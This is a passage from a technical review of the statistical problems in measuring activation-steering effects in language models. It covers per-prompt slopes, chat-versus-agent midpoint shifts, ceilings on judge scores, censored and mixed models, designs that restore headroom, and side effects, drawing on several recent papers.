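Tan and colleagues also calculated the slope for each prompt separately, using 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. The slope varied widely within every behaviour, and for some prompts it was negative, so steering towards the behaviour made the model less likely to choose it. In several datasets, almost half the prompts had negative slopes.

An average slope hides the fact that steering has opposite effects on different prompts. If half of the prompts have a slope of 3 and the other half have a slope of −1, the mean is 1, the same as if every prompt had a slope of 1. Accuracy could hide this too, because the model still gives the same answer when steering lowers $d$ from 5 to 4.

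Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had balanced the answer positions when they extracted the vectors, but some behaviours were still easier to steer when the target answer was "A", and others when it was "B". Many were easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No". Correcting a model's general preference for one letter would not remove this variation, because that preference shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

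Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reported the size of the steering effect and its reliability separately. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 of these datasets, mostly at $\alpha = 1$. They measured size by the average change in $d$, and reliability by the share of prompts on which $d$ moved the wrong way. That share was about a third overall and ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets.

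They also extracted vectors with seven types of prompt, which differed, for instance, in whether they included instructions or worked examples. Vectors from all seven types raised $d$ on average, and no type was clearly best. Yet vectors for the same behaviour sometimes pointed in very different directions (cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86), so similar average effects are weak evidence that two vectors do the same thing inside the model.

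The effect tended to be larger and more reliable when the activation differences of individual training examples agreed closely in direction with the steering vector, and when that direction clearly separated activations for the two opposite answers. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when a model does not represent the behaviour as a single coherent direction. They tested only one model, and only on multiple-choice questions.

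Prompts that steering pushes in the wrong direction can also limit efficacy. Suppose the log-odds are $-4 + 2\alpha$ on 70% of prompts and $-4 - \alpha$ on the rest. As the steering strength $\alpha$ increases, the average success rate levels off at 70%, well below the metric's ceiling, although the log-odds on every prompt are still changing. A researcher who plots only the average might conclude that the vector has stopped having an effect, when it is still pushing 30% of the prompts further from success.

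### When does a slope mislead?

If the log-odds of success at steering strength $\alpha$ are $b + a\alpha$, the success rate reaches 50% at $\alpha = -b/a$. This midpoint depends on both the slope $a$ and the starting log-odds $b$, so the slope alone doesn't determine it.

| Log-odds | Slope | Strength needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $-4 + \alpha$ | 1 | 4 |
| $-2 + \alpha$ | 1 | 2 |
| $-4 + 2\alpha$ | 2 | 2 |

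Changing the prompt so that the starting log-odds rise from −4 to −2 halves the strength needed to reach log-odds of 0, but leaves the slope at 1. A researcher who compares slopes would conclude that the vector works equally well with both prompts, which is true of how much each unit of $\alpha$ adds but not of what strength to use.

The slope also depends on the range of strengths when the logit difference itself levels off. Suppose $d$ changes by 2 per unit of $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 and is flat outside that range. With strengths spaced 0.5 apart, the fitted slope is 2 over strengths from −1 to 1, 1.57 from −1.5 to 1.5, and 0.90 from −3 to 3. A vector with a steady slope of 1.5 would rank below this one in the first two ranges and above it in the widest. The slope can also miss an effect. If strong steering damages the model and lowers $d$ equally in both directions, the slope is 0, as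 it would be for a vector that does nothing.

Tan and colleagues recalculated their scores over other ranges and found that the overall trends hardly changed, so this problem probably did not drive their results. Vector length is harder to rule out when comparing behaviours. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), which uses the same slope, the more steerable datasets tended to have larger activation differences that agreed more in direction. Averaging such differences gives a longer vector, which shifts the activations more at the same $\alpha$.

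Leaving the vectors at their original lengths can be reasonable, because at $\alpha = 1$ a difference-of-means vector moves the average activation for one answer exactly onto the average for the other. The multiplier therefore has a similar meaning for every behaviour. But comparing the directions' effects per unit of length would require rescaling the vectors first. Differences in length could not explain the wrong-way prompts, because multiplying a vector by a positive number does not reverse its direction.

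### Whole curves in chat and in agents

Researchers also use ratios of effects to measure whether a vector still works in a new setting. Tan and colleagues tested two vectors under the same prompt, one extracted under that prompt and the other under a different one, and divided the second vector's slope by the first's. They excluded cases where the first vector's slope was below 0.25, since the ratio would then be mostly noise.

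*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) tested a simpler ratio, the change steering causes in a model's behaviour as an agent divided by the change it causes in ordinary chat. The agent prompts placed the same task inside a loop of reasoning and calls to dummy tools. The preprint's first version, from July 2026, measured the ratio at one strength and treated it as a fixed property of each model, so that a model either amplified or weakened steering in agents. The revised version measures the effect at many strengths in both settings.

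The ratio depended heavily on strength. When Pinto steered models to refuse more requests, the ratio ranged from 0.067 to 1.108 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 10.05 to 0.835 in Qwen 2.5 7B. In all five pairs of curves in the analysis, including some from experiments that made models refuse less, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. Every model in the analysis could therefore count as an amplifier or an attenuator, depending on the strength.

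The ratio reaches extreme values because agents in Qwen respond to weaker steering than chat does. At low strengths, the agent's behaviour has started to change while the chat behaviour is still near its floor, so dividing by the tiny chat effect gives a very large ratio. At high strengths, both are close to their plateaus, so the ratio must be close to 1.

Pinto then looked for models that would seem alike at one strength each. Llama's ratio was 1.002 at a strength of 9, and Qwen's was 1.040 at a strength of 53, with overlapping confidence intervals. The midpoints show that Llama needs stronger steering as an agent than in chat and Qwen needs much weaker steering, but these two ratios alone would suggest that steering carries over to agents almost perfectly in both models.

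| Model, steered to refuse more | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as agent | Shift (95% interval) | Agent midpoint divided by chat midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | +1.013 (0.777 to 1.273) | 1.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.76 | 17.53 | −0.237 (−1.303 to 0.818) | 0.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.01 | 20.64 | −12.368 (−13.726 to −10.876) | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | −886 (−945 to −806) | 0.62 |

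The strengths of 9 and 53 are each at least 1.5 times both midpoints for their model, so saturation would produce near-equal ratios. Pinto also found the match by searching 80 combinations of curves and strengths, nine of which had overlapping intervals. The example proves that equal ratios can conceal opposite shifts, but not that they often do.

Summarizing the same outputs differently could reverse the conclusion. Pinto divided the areas under Llama's two curves and got a ratio of 0.966, with an interval entirely below 1. At the highest strength alone, the ratio was 1.108, with an interval entirely above 1.

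The last column of the table is the best for comparing models, because a unit of $\alpha$ means something different in each. Gemma's shift is about 70 times as large as that of Qwen 2.5 7B in raw units, yet both models reach the midpoint as agents at a little over 60% of the strength they need in chat. Expressing strength relative to the length of the residual stream reduces the differences between models but doesn't remove them. Across the six pairs of curves that passed Pinto's checks, the highest chat midpoint was 479 times the lowest in raw units and 22 times the lowest after this adjustment.

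The length of the residual stream vector does not explain the shifts either. The vector was 9% to 14% shorter in the agent setting for all five pairs of curves in which Pinto measured it. The same $\alpha$ was therefore larger relative to the residual stream in that setting, which should have lowered every midpoint, but Llama's rose.

#### How strong is the evidence?

Vectors A and B prove mathematically that a ratio at one strength cannot separate potency from efficacy. It is much less certain that models shift in opposite directions, because only Llama had a clear upward shift. When Pinto applied a stricter rule that excludes the highest strengths, Llama's shift was 1.352, but the interval (−0.034 to 1.587) no longer excluded zero.

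The cause of the shifts is also unclear. Only the chat prompt contained a sentence encouraging the model to comply. Leaving that sentence out of the agent prompt could make refusal easier to produce, which would lower the agent midpoint even if the tools and the loop had no effect.

A midpoint difference also only summarizes how two curves differ. Moving one curve sideways fitted the data better than stretching it vertically in all five pairs of curves, or in four of five under the stricter rule. But the curves were not exact shifted copies of each other. Llama's shift was 1.247 at 10% of the response and 0.779 at 90%. The size of the shifts varied by up to a factor of three depending on the type of S-shaped curve Pinto fitted, but their direction was much more stable.

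The upper plateaus in chat and agent settings differed by no more than 0.013, but Pinto does not conclude that steering was equally effective in both. If both curves end at the limit of a bounded score, they will agree there even if the underlying quantity differs. Pinto also dropped incoherent outputs before fitting, so the rates at high strengths describe only the coherent ones.

Pinto hoped to show that midpoints allow a comparison when a ceiling or floor makes the ratio impossible to calculate. In the first version, three model families had this problem. In the new experiments, which used better-chosen strengths, every pair of curves had a usable ratio at some strength, so there was no such case to test and the question remains open. The work is a single-author preprint, and an automated system wrote the analysis plans, ran the experiments and scored the results under Pinto's direction.

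### What does a midpoint need?

Pinto fitted a midpoint only if the chat and agent data each included at least five strengths, with the highest at least four times the lowest and the midpoint between them. Only one of the 25 pairs of curves in the raw data behind the preprint's first version met this rule. Most steering studies choose strengths that work well, and these tend to cluster near the plateau. If a researcher tests vector A only at strengths of 8, 10 and 12, the success rates are 98.2%, 99.8% and 99.97%, so a small sampling error could move the estimated midpoint a long way.

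A researcher who tests only weak steering has a different problem, because estimating the midpoint requires knowing the upper plateau. At strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 3, vector A succeeds 1.8%, 4.7%, 11.9% and 26.9% of the time. A curve with an upper plateau of 60% and a midpoint of 3.2 matches all four rates to within half a percentage point, but A's true plateau is 100% and its midpoint is 4. The researcher would need to test stronger steering to find this out.

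If the task has two possible answers, a researcher can compare steering results without a plateau by finding the strength at which the logit difference $d$ crosses zero on a prompt, where the success probability is 50%. The crossing has to lie within the range tested, because $d$ may stop changing linearly with strength before it reaches zero.

The text also has to remain coherent on the part of the curve that determines the midpoint. In Pinto's results for Olmo 2 7B, steered to refuse more as an agent, the measured rise in refusals was 0.995 at a strength of 30, but only 23% of outputs were coherent. At a strength of 43, the measured rise was −0.005, and only 2 of 200 outputs were coherent. The fitting procedure could not estimate the uncertainty for those two outputs, so it used the smallest value it allowed and gave them far too much weight.

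The fitted curve therefore sloped downwards, with a midpoint of 37.1 in the range where the text was becoming incoherent. Compared with chat, this looked like a shift of +20.4, which would have strongly supported upward shifts. The point where the measured responses first crossed 0.5 gave a shift of −3.6 instead. Pinto excluded the result and accepted neither number as the true shift.

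## What can be done when the outcome is a judge's score or a success rate?

Finding where the logit difference crosses zero works for questions with two fixed answers. When a model is steered toward joy, its reply to an open question can express joy in many ways, so there is no single pair of tokens to compare. Researchers usually have a judge model rate each reply, or they count the replies that succeed. Both measures are bounded, and neither corresponds to a single logit in the steered model.

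### How judge ratings flatten

Suppose a judge rates how strongly a reply expresses a concept as 0, 1 or 2. In a simple model, each reply has an underlying strength $\eta$, and the log-odds are $\eta$ for a rating of at least 1 and $\eta - 3$ for a rating of 2. Raising $\eta$ from 0 to 3 lifts the mean rating from 0.55 to 1.45, but raising it from 6 to 9 lifts the mean only from 1.950 to 1.997.

*AxBench* combines three such ratings by harmonic mean, so a reply can receive only five overall scores: 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. Of the 27 possible combinations of ratings, 19 contain a zero and therefore score 0. A reply with no trace of the concept gets the same score as an unreadable reply that strongly expresses it.

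In AxBench's steering results, the floor is a bigger problem than the ceiling. The highest average is 1.075, for prompting, which is well below the ceiling of 2. Five of the eleven methods tested on both models averaged less than 0.16 across the four combinations of model and layer. Since the lowest score above zero is 1, a method that averages 0.1 scored above zero on at most 10% of its replies.

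AxBench also reports how often each method beats steering with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations. A tie counts as half a win. At layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, the supervised steering vector (SSV) averaged 0.008 but had a win rate of 34%. Each concept's final score comes from five replies, so one successful reply raises it to at least 0.2. With an average of 0.008, SSV can have scored above zero, and so won outright, on at most 4% of the concepts. Ties must account for at least 30 of the 34 percentage points, so both methods must have scored zero on at least 60% of the concepts.

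A score near zero on this scale may also reflect the set-up more than the method. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, SSV averaged 0.001 in AxBench. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* trained SSV on different data and found that it raised the concept rating by 0.706 but lowered relevance by 0.541 and fluency by 0.348. The separate ratings show that the method introduces the concept but damages the text, which an overall score near zero would not show.

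#### Scores from 0 to 100

A scale with more steps can show smaller differences, but it still has a ceiling. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, had GPT-4.1 rate replies from 0 to 100. They scored each reply by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probability for each, rather than using the single rating the judge would output. If the judge gives 100 a probability of 0.7 and 90 a probability of 0.3, the reply scores 97. This distinguishes replies that would otherwise all score 100, until the judge puts all of its probability on 100.

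On personality traits in Llama 3.1 8B, steering and prompting scored about the same, at 90.8 and 87.9. But across all of Bas and Novak's trials, steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompting. Those averages include behaviours that steering handled badly, such as imitating Marie Curie, so steering may harm relevance and coherence less on personality traits alone.

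### Comparing methods at equal text quality

Stronger steering usually produces more of the trait but less coherent text, so a method can get a higher trait score just because the researcher steered harder. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, avoid this by comparing methods at the same coherence. For each method, they search for steering strengths that give coherence just above and just below a target, then interpolate the trait score. If one strength gives a coherence of 84 and a trait score of 90, and a slightly higher one gives 76 and 96, the trait score at a coherence of 80 is 93.

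Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, and sampled ten replies to each of 20 questions per trait. The table gives the average trait scores in Qwen 2.5 7B for four methods that intervene at every layer. Two add the same vector at every token, and the other two learn a separate strength for each token. In each pair, they trained one method to reproduce the activations that a steering prompt causes and the other to make the prompted replies more likely.

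| Method | Trait score at coherence 80 | Trait score at the coherence of prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Same strength, trained on activations | 96.1 | 83.6 |
| Same strength, trained on replies | 96.1 | 73.6 |
| Strength per token, trained on activations | 96.8 | 83.9 |
| Strength per token, trained on replies | 95.3 | 65.7 |
| Prompting | – | 71.6 |

At a coherence of 80, the four methods' trait scores are within 1.5 points of one another. When steering is weakened to match the coherence that prompting achieves, the scores spread over 18 points, and the first two methods, which tied at the lower coherence, are 10 points apart. Both columns use the same trait score, so the separation comes from the headroom that weaker steering leaves.

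The ranking of methods can also change with the coherence level at which they are compared. In Llama 3.2 3B, at a coherence of 80, the fixed-strength method trained on replies scored 98.2 and the other method trained on replies scored 97.5. At the coherence of prompting, the fixed-strength method scored 85.6 and the other scored 94.4. Reversals also occur far from the ceiling. Among the methods that steer only one layer of Qwen, a plain difference of means scored 74.8 at the lower coherence level, compared with 71.6 for a vector trained on activations. At the higher level, the scores were 34.8 and 48.8. Comparing methods at a single coherence level is therefore no more reliable than comparing them at a single strength, and a plot of trait score against coherence is better than either.

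Matching steering strengths by coherence also depends on the judge, since coherence is a bounded rating too. When steering is weak, coherence hardly changes with strength, so a small error in the coherence score can shift the matched strength considerably. Replies with equal coherence can also differ in relevance. Heyman and Vandeputte's best method beat prompting on AxBench in Gemma 2 2B, by 0.871 to 0.731, because its replies expressed the concept more strongly, but its replies were noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

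### What can statistics recover from a perfect score?

If a steered model succeeds in 100 of 100 trials, the estimated rate is 100% and the estimated log-odds are infinite, but the data still give a lower bound. A true rate of $p$ produces 100 successes in a row with probability $p^{100}$, which falls to 5% at $p = 0.05^{1/100} = 0.970$. The one-sided 95% lower bound is therefore about 97%, or log-odds of 3.5, and the data put no upper bound on the log-odds.

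When every trial succeeds, adding trials raises the lower bound on the success rate slowly. With 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, the bound is 99.7%, or log-odds of 5.8. A researcher needs to observe failures to distinguish log-odds of 6 from log-odds of 8, and 1,000 trials would produce an average of 2.5 failures at 6 and 0.3 at 8.

Small differences near the ceiling are also weaker evidence than they look. If one method succeeds in 100 of 100 trials and another in 97 of 100, Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.25. The difference would be significant at the 5% level only if the second method failed at least six times.

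#### Continuity corrections

A common way to avoid infinite log-odds is to add half a success and half a failure:

$$\log\frac{s + 0.5}{f + 0.5},$$

where $s$ is the number of successes and $f$ the number of failures. This works well when there are some of each. For perfect scores, it gives 3.0 after 10 trials, 5.3 after 100 and 7.6 after 1,000. The number of trials alone determines these values, so a vector tested on 1,000 prompts would appear much stronger than one tested on 100, even if they were the same vector.

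#### Logistic mixed models

The lower bound of 97% assumes 100 independent trials. Steering studies often sample several replies to each prompt, and replies to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If the 100 trials are ten replies to each of ten prompts, and replies to the same prompt always have the same outcome, there are only ten independent observations and the lower bound is 74%.

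The psycholinguist Florian Jaeger dealt with a similar problem in *Categorical Data Analysis* (2008). Experimenters in his field routinely ran analyses of variance on percentages of correct answers. He argued that this can produce spurious effects, even after the usual transformation of the percentages, and recommended logistic mixed models instead. For steering, such a model could be

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + u_i + (\beta_1 + w_i)\,x_j,$$

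where $p_{ij}$ is the success rate on prompt $i$ in condition $j$, and $x_j$ is 1 with steering and 0 without. The average effect of steering is $\beta_1$. Each prompt has its own starting point, through $u_i$, and its own response to steering, through $w_i$. The model measures effects in log-odds and does not count ten replies to one prompt as ten independent results. For ratings of 0, 1 and 2, the equivalent is an ordinal model with one threshold for each step, like the one used above to show how ratings flatten.

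If every steered reply succeeds, the data alone don't give a finite estimate of $\beta_1$. The probability of 100 successes in 100 independent trials is 0.51 with log-odds of 5, 0.995 with log-odds of 10, and almost exactly 1 with log-odds of 20. Because the fit keeps improving as the effect grows, the software reports a huge coefficient with a huge standard error, or fails to converge. A prior that makes enormous effects unlikely keeps the estimate finite, but then the prior determines how far the estimate is above the lower bound.

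#### Censored outcomes

For scores from 0 to 100, a researcher can treat a 100 as "at least 100" by using a censored-outcome model, often called a Tobit model. In this model, each reply has an underlying score $y^*$, usually assumed to be normally distributed, that can go above 100. A reply scored 100 contributes the probability that $y^*$ is 100 or more to the likelihood.

Suppose the underlying scores of three methods average 100, 110 and 120, each with a standard deviation of 10.

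| Underlying mean | Replies recorded as 100 | Recorded mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 96.0 |
| 110 | 84% | 99.2 |
| 120 | 98% | 99.9 |

The recorded means differ by less than 4 points. The model can still recover the underlying means from the share of replies at the limit and the spread of those below it. But this assumes that the normal distribution holds above the limit, where there are no data. A judge may also bunch its ratings at 95 instead of 100, which leaves no exact limit at which to censor them. And if every reply scores 100, any sufficiently high mean fits perfectly, which is the same problem the logistic model has.

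None of these methods can rank two interventions that both succeeded on every trial with the same design, because their data are identical.

### Designs that restore headroom

Collecting different data usually helps more than using a more sophisticated analysis. Suppose steering adds 1 to the log-odds of success. If the baseline is 50%, the success rate rises to 73%, and a researcher needs about 66 replies per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% level. If the baseline is 98%, the rate rises to 99.3%, and the researcher needs about 1,350 replies per condition.

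To find prompts with a baseline near the middle, a researcher can run the unsteered model on a large pool and keep those that succeed between, say, 30% and 70% of the time. The researcher then has to measure the baseline again on new replies, because some prompts will have landed in the middle by chance and their success rates would move back towards 0% or 100% even without steering. Choosing harder prompts also changes what the experiment measures, since a vector that helps on borderline requests may do little on the requests users normally send.

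Lowering steering strengths brings success rates down from the ceiling without changing the prompts. The strengths should be low enough for success rates to differ between methods, and the researcher should choose them before seeing which method wins.

#### Paired preferences

A judge can also compare two replies directly. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, steered models to emphasise particular values, such as social justice or technical and economic concerns, in answers about climate policy. Their judges saw a steered and an unsteered answer to the same question and chose the one that emphasised a given value more. Pan and colleagues had found that absolute ratings of the same data were too coarse to detect subtle shifts in emphasis, with an $R^2$ below 0.03.

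Their preference rates were mostly between 43% and 58%, where a rate is most sensitive. With stronger steering, though, comparisons against an unsteered reply also have a ceiling. Suppose method A beats the unsteered model 99% of the time and method B beats it 99.9% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of winning equal the difference between two competitors' scores, B would beat A 91% of the time. A few dozen direct comparisons between the two steered replies could therefore detect a difference that is only 0.9 percentage points when each is compared with the unsteered reply.

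Paired judgements can still measure the wrong thing. A judge may prefer the longer reply. It may also prefer the one it reads first, so each pair should appear in both orders. And a reply that repeats the target word in every sentence may win on emphasis even if it is worse.

#### Fixed continuations

The closest equivalent to a logit difference for open-ended text is to write two replies in advance, $y_+$ with the behaviour and $y_-$ without it, and measure how likely the model is to produce each one:

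$$\log P(y_+ \mid \text{prompt}) - \log P(y_- \mid \text{prompt}).$$

A difference in log-probability can be used instead of a judge's score or a success rate. Each term in the difference is the sum of the log-probabilities of a reply's tokens, so computing it requires no sampling and no judge. The difference can keep changing once all the sampled replies show the behaviour. Xu and colleagues used a difference of this kind to show that steering effects level off in the model as well as in the score.

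The difference between two replies' log-probabilities, like the logit difference in patching, can rise when the model is damaged, so a researcher should also check each log-probability separately. Suppose they are −40 and −46 without steering, and −90 and −110 with it. The difference has grown from 6 to 20, but both replies have become far less likely, which could mean that the model is now producing nonsense. The difference also depends on which replies are chosen, since a steered model may readily express joy in words that neither reply contains. Once the model has the opening of a refusal, the rest is easy to predict, so the first few tokens may account for most of the difference. Using several pairs of replies with matched lengths reduces both problems.

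### Swapping the answer options

Multiple-choice questions don't need a judge, but a model's preference for an option's position can push accuracy towards its ceiling. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Less is Enough* while studying how synthetic training data affects steering. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 12 for sycophancy and survival instinct, with multipliers from −1 to 1. They asked every question twice, swapping options A and B the second time, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right option both times.

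Standard accuracy rose steeply with the multiplier, while accuracy under the stricter rule rose more gradually. Li and colleagues conclude that the model tended to prefer option A whatever it contained, and that standard accuracy therefore overstated how well steering worked.

Suppose the content of the options gives the target answer a logit lead of $c$, and position adds 2 if the target is option A and subtracts 2 if it is option B. When the target is option A, the model chooses it whenever $c$ exceeds −2, even though a negative $c$ means that the content favours the other answer. The model chooses the target in both positions only when $c$ exceeds 2. If most targets in a test are option A, standard accuracy can be almost perfect before steering has changed which answer the model prefers based on content.

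Part of the gap between the two accuracies comes from the stricter rule rather than from position bias. A model that guesses at random is right 50% of the time on one order and 25% of the time on both. A model that is right 90% of the time on each order, with independent errors and no preference for a position, would be right on both 81% of the time. To measure the bias, a researcher can report accuracy separately for each order. Averaging the logit difference over the two orders is a better measure of the steering effect. In the example, the average of $c + 2$ and $c - 2$ is $c$, so the bias cancels without reducing the answer to a pass or a fail.

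### When methods tie on the target score

Methods that are equally good at producing a behaviour may differ in what else they change. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* compares 23 methods on 15 measures, including general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. In Gemma 2 2B, three methods raised the concept rating by nearly the same amount: a fixed instruction in the prompt; S-PSR, the single-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which sets a separate strength for each token; and HyperSteer, which uses a second network to generate a steering vector from a description of the concept.

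| Method | Gain in concept | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency | Improvement kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.019 | 98% |
| S-PSR | 0.784 | 0.592 | 0.377 | 82% |
| HyperSteer | 0.793 | 0.343 | 0.156 | 57% |

The gains differ by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 2, but S-PSR loses 20 times as much fluency as the fixed instruction. HyperSteer's weakness appears mainly when the prompts are in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. With those prompts, its concept gain is almost unchanged at 0.800, but its relevance loss more than doubles to 0.721 and its fluency loss almost triples to 0.446. These losses lower the combined score, which the last column uses, but don't affect the concept rating.

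Counting these side effects can also change which method looks best overall. On AxBench with Gemma 2 9B, the all-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method scored 1.120, compared with 1.075 for prompting. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, which averages eleven side effects with equal weight, no activation steering method produced more of the concept than a tailored prompt without also causing more damage. That result depends partly on how the side effects are weighted, and the measure of each side effect has limits too. If a small model already fails most mathematics problems, its score on them cannot fall much further, so low measured damage may be a floor effect.

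Pan and colleagues measured a narrower side effect they call spillover, which is how often judges thought that steering towards one value had also increased the emphasis on others. They compared steering vectors before and after a correction that cancels the overlap between vectors for different values. For one type of vector, the correction raised the target preference rate only from 55.2% to 56.8%, but lowered spillover from 49.4% to 42.9%. A researcher who recorded only the target rate would have concluded that the correction did almost nothing.

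Methods with the same score can also differ when the prompt changes. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses one fixed steering strength for each method to test control, general ability and robustness to altered prompts. On refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, two methods both scored 0.77 on APC, the control measure used to choose the strength, but one had a variance of 0.11 and the other 0.05. On hallucination in the same model, contrastive activation addition scored 0.78 with ordinary prompts and 0.67 when the prompt assigned the model a role.

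In one of their results, accuracy did not reflect an effect even though it was not near its floor or ceiling. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the same method left accuracy on the hallucination questions at 0.58 but raised APC from 0.53 to 0.60.
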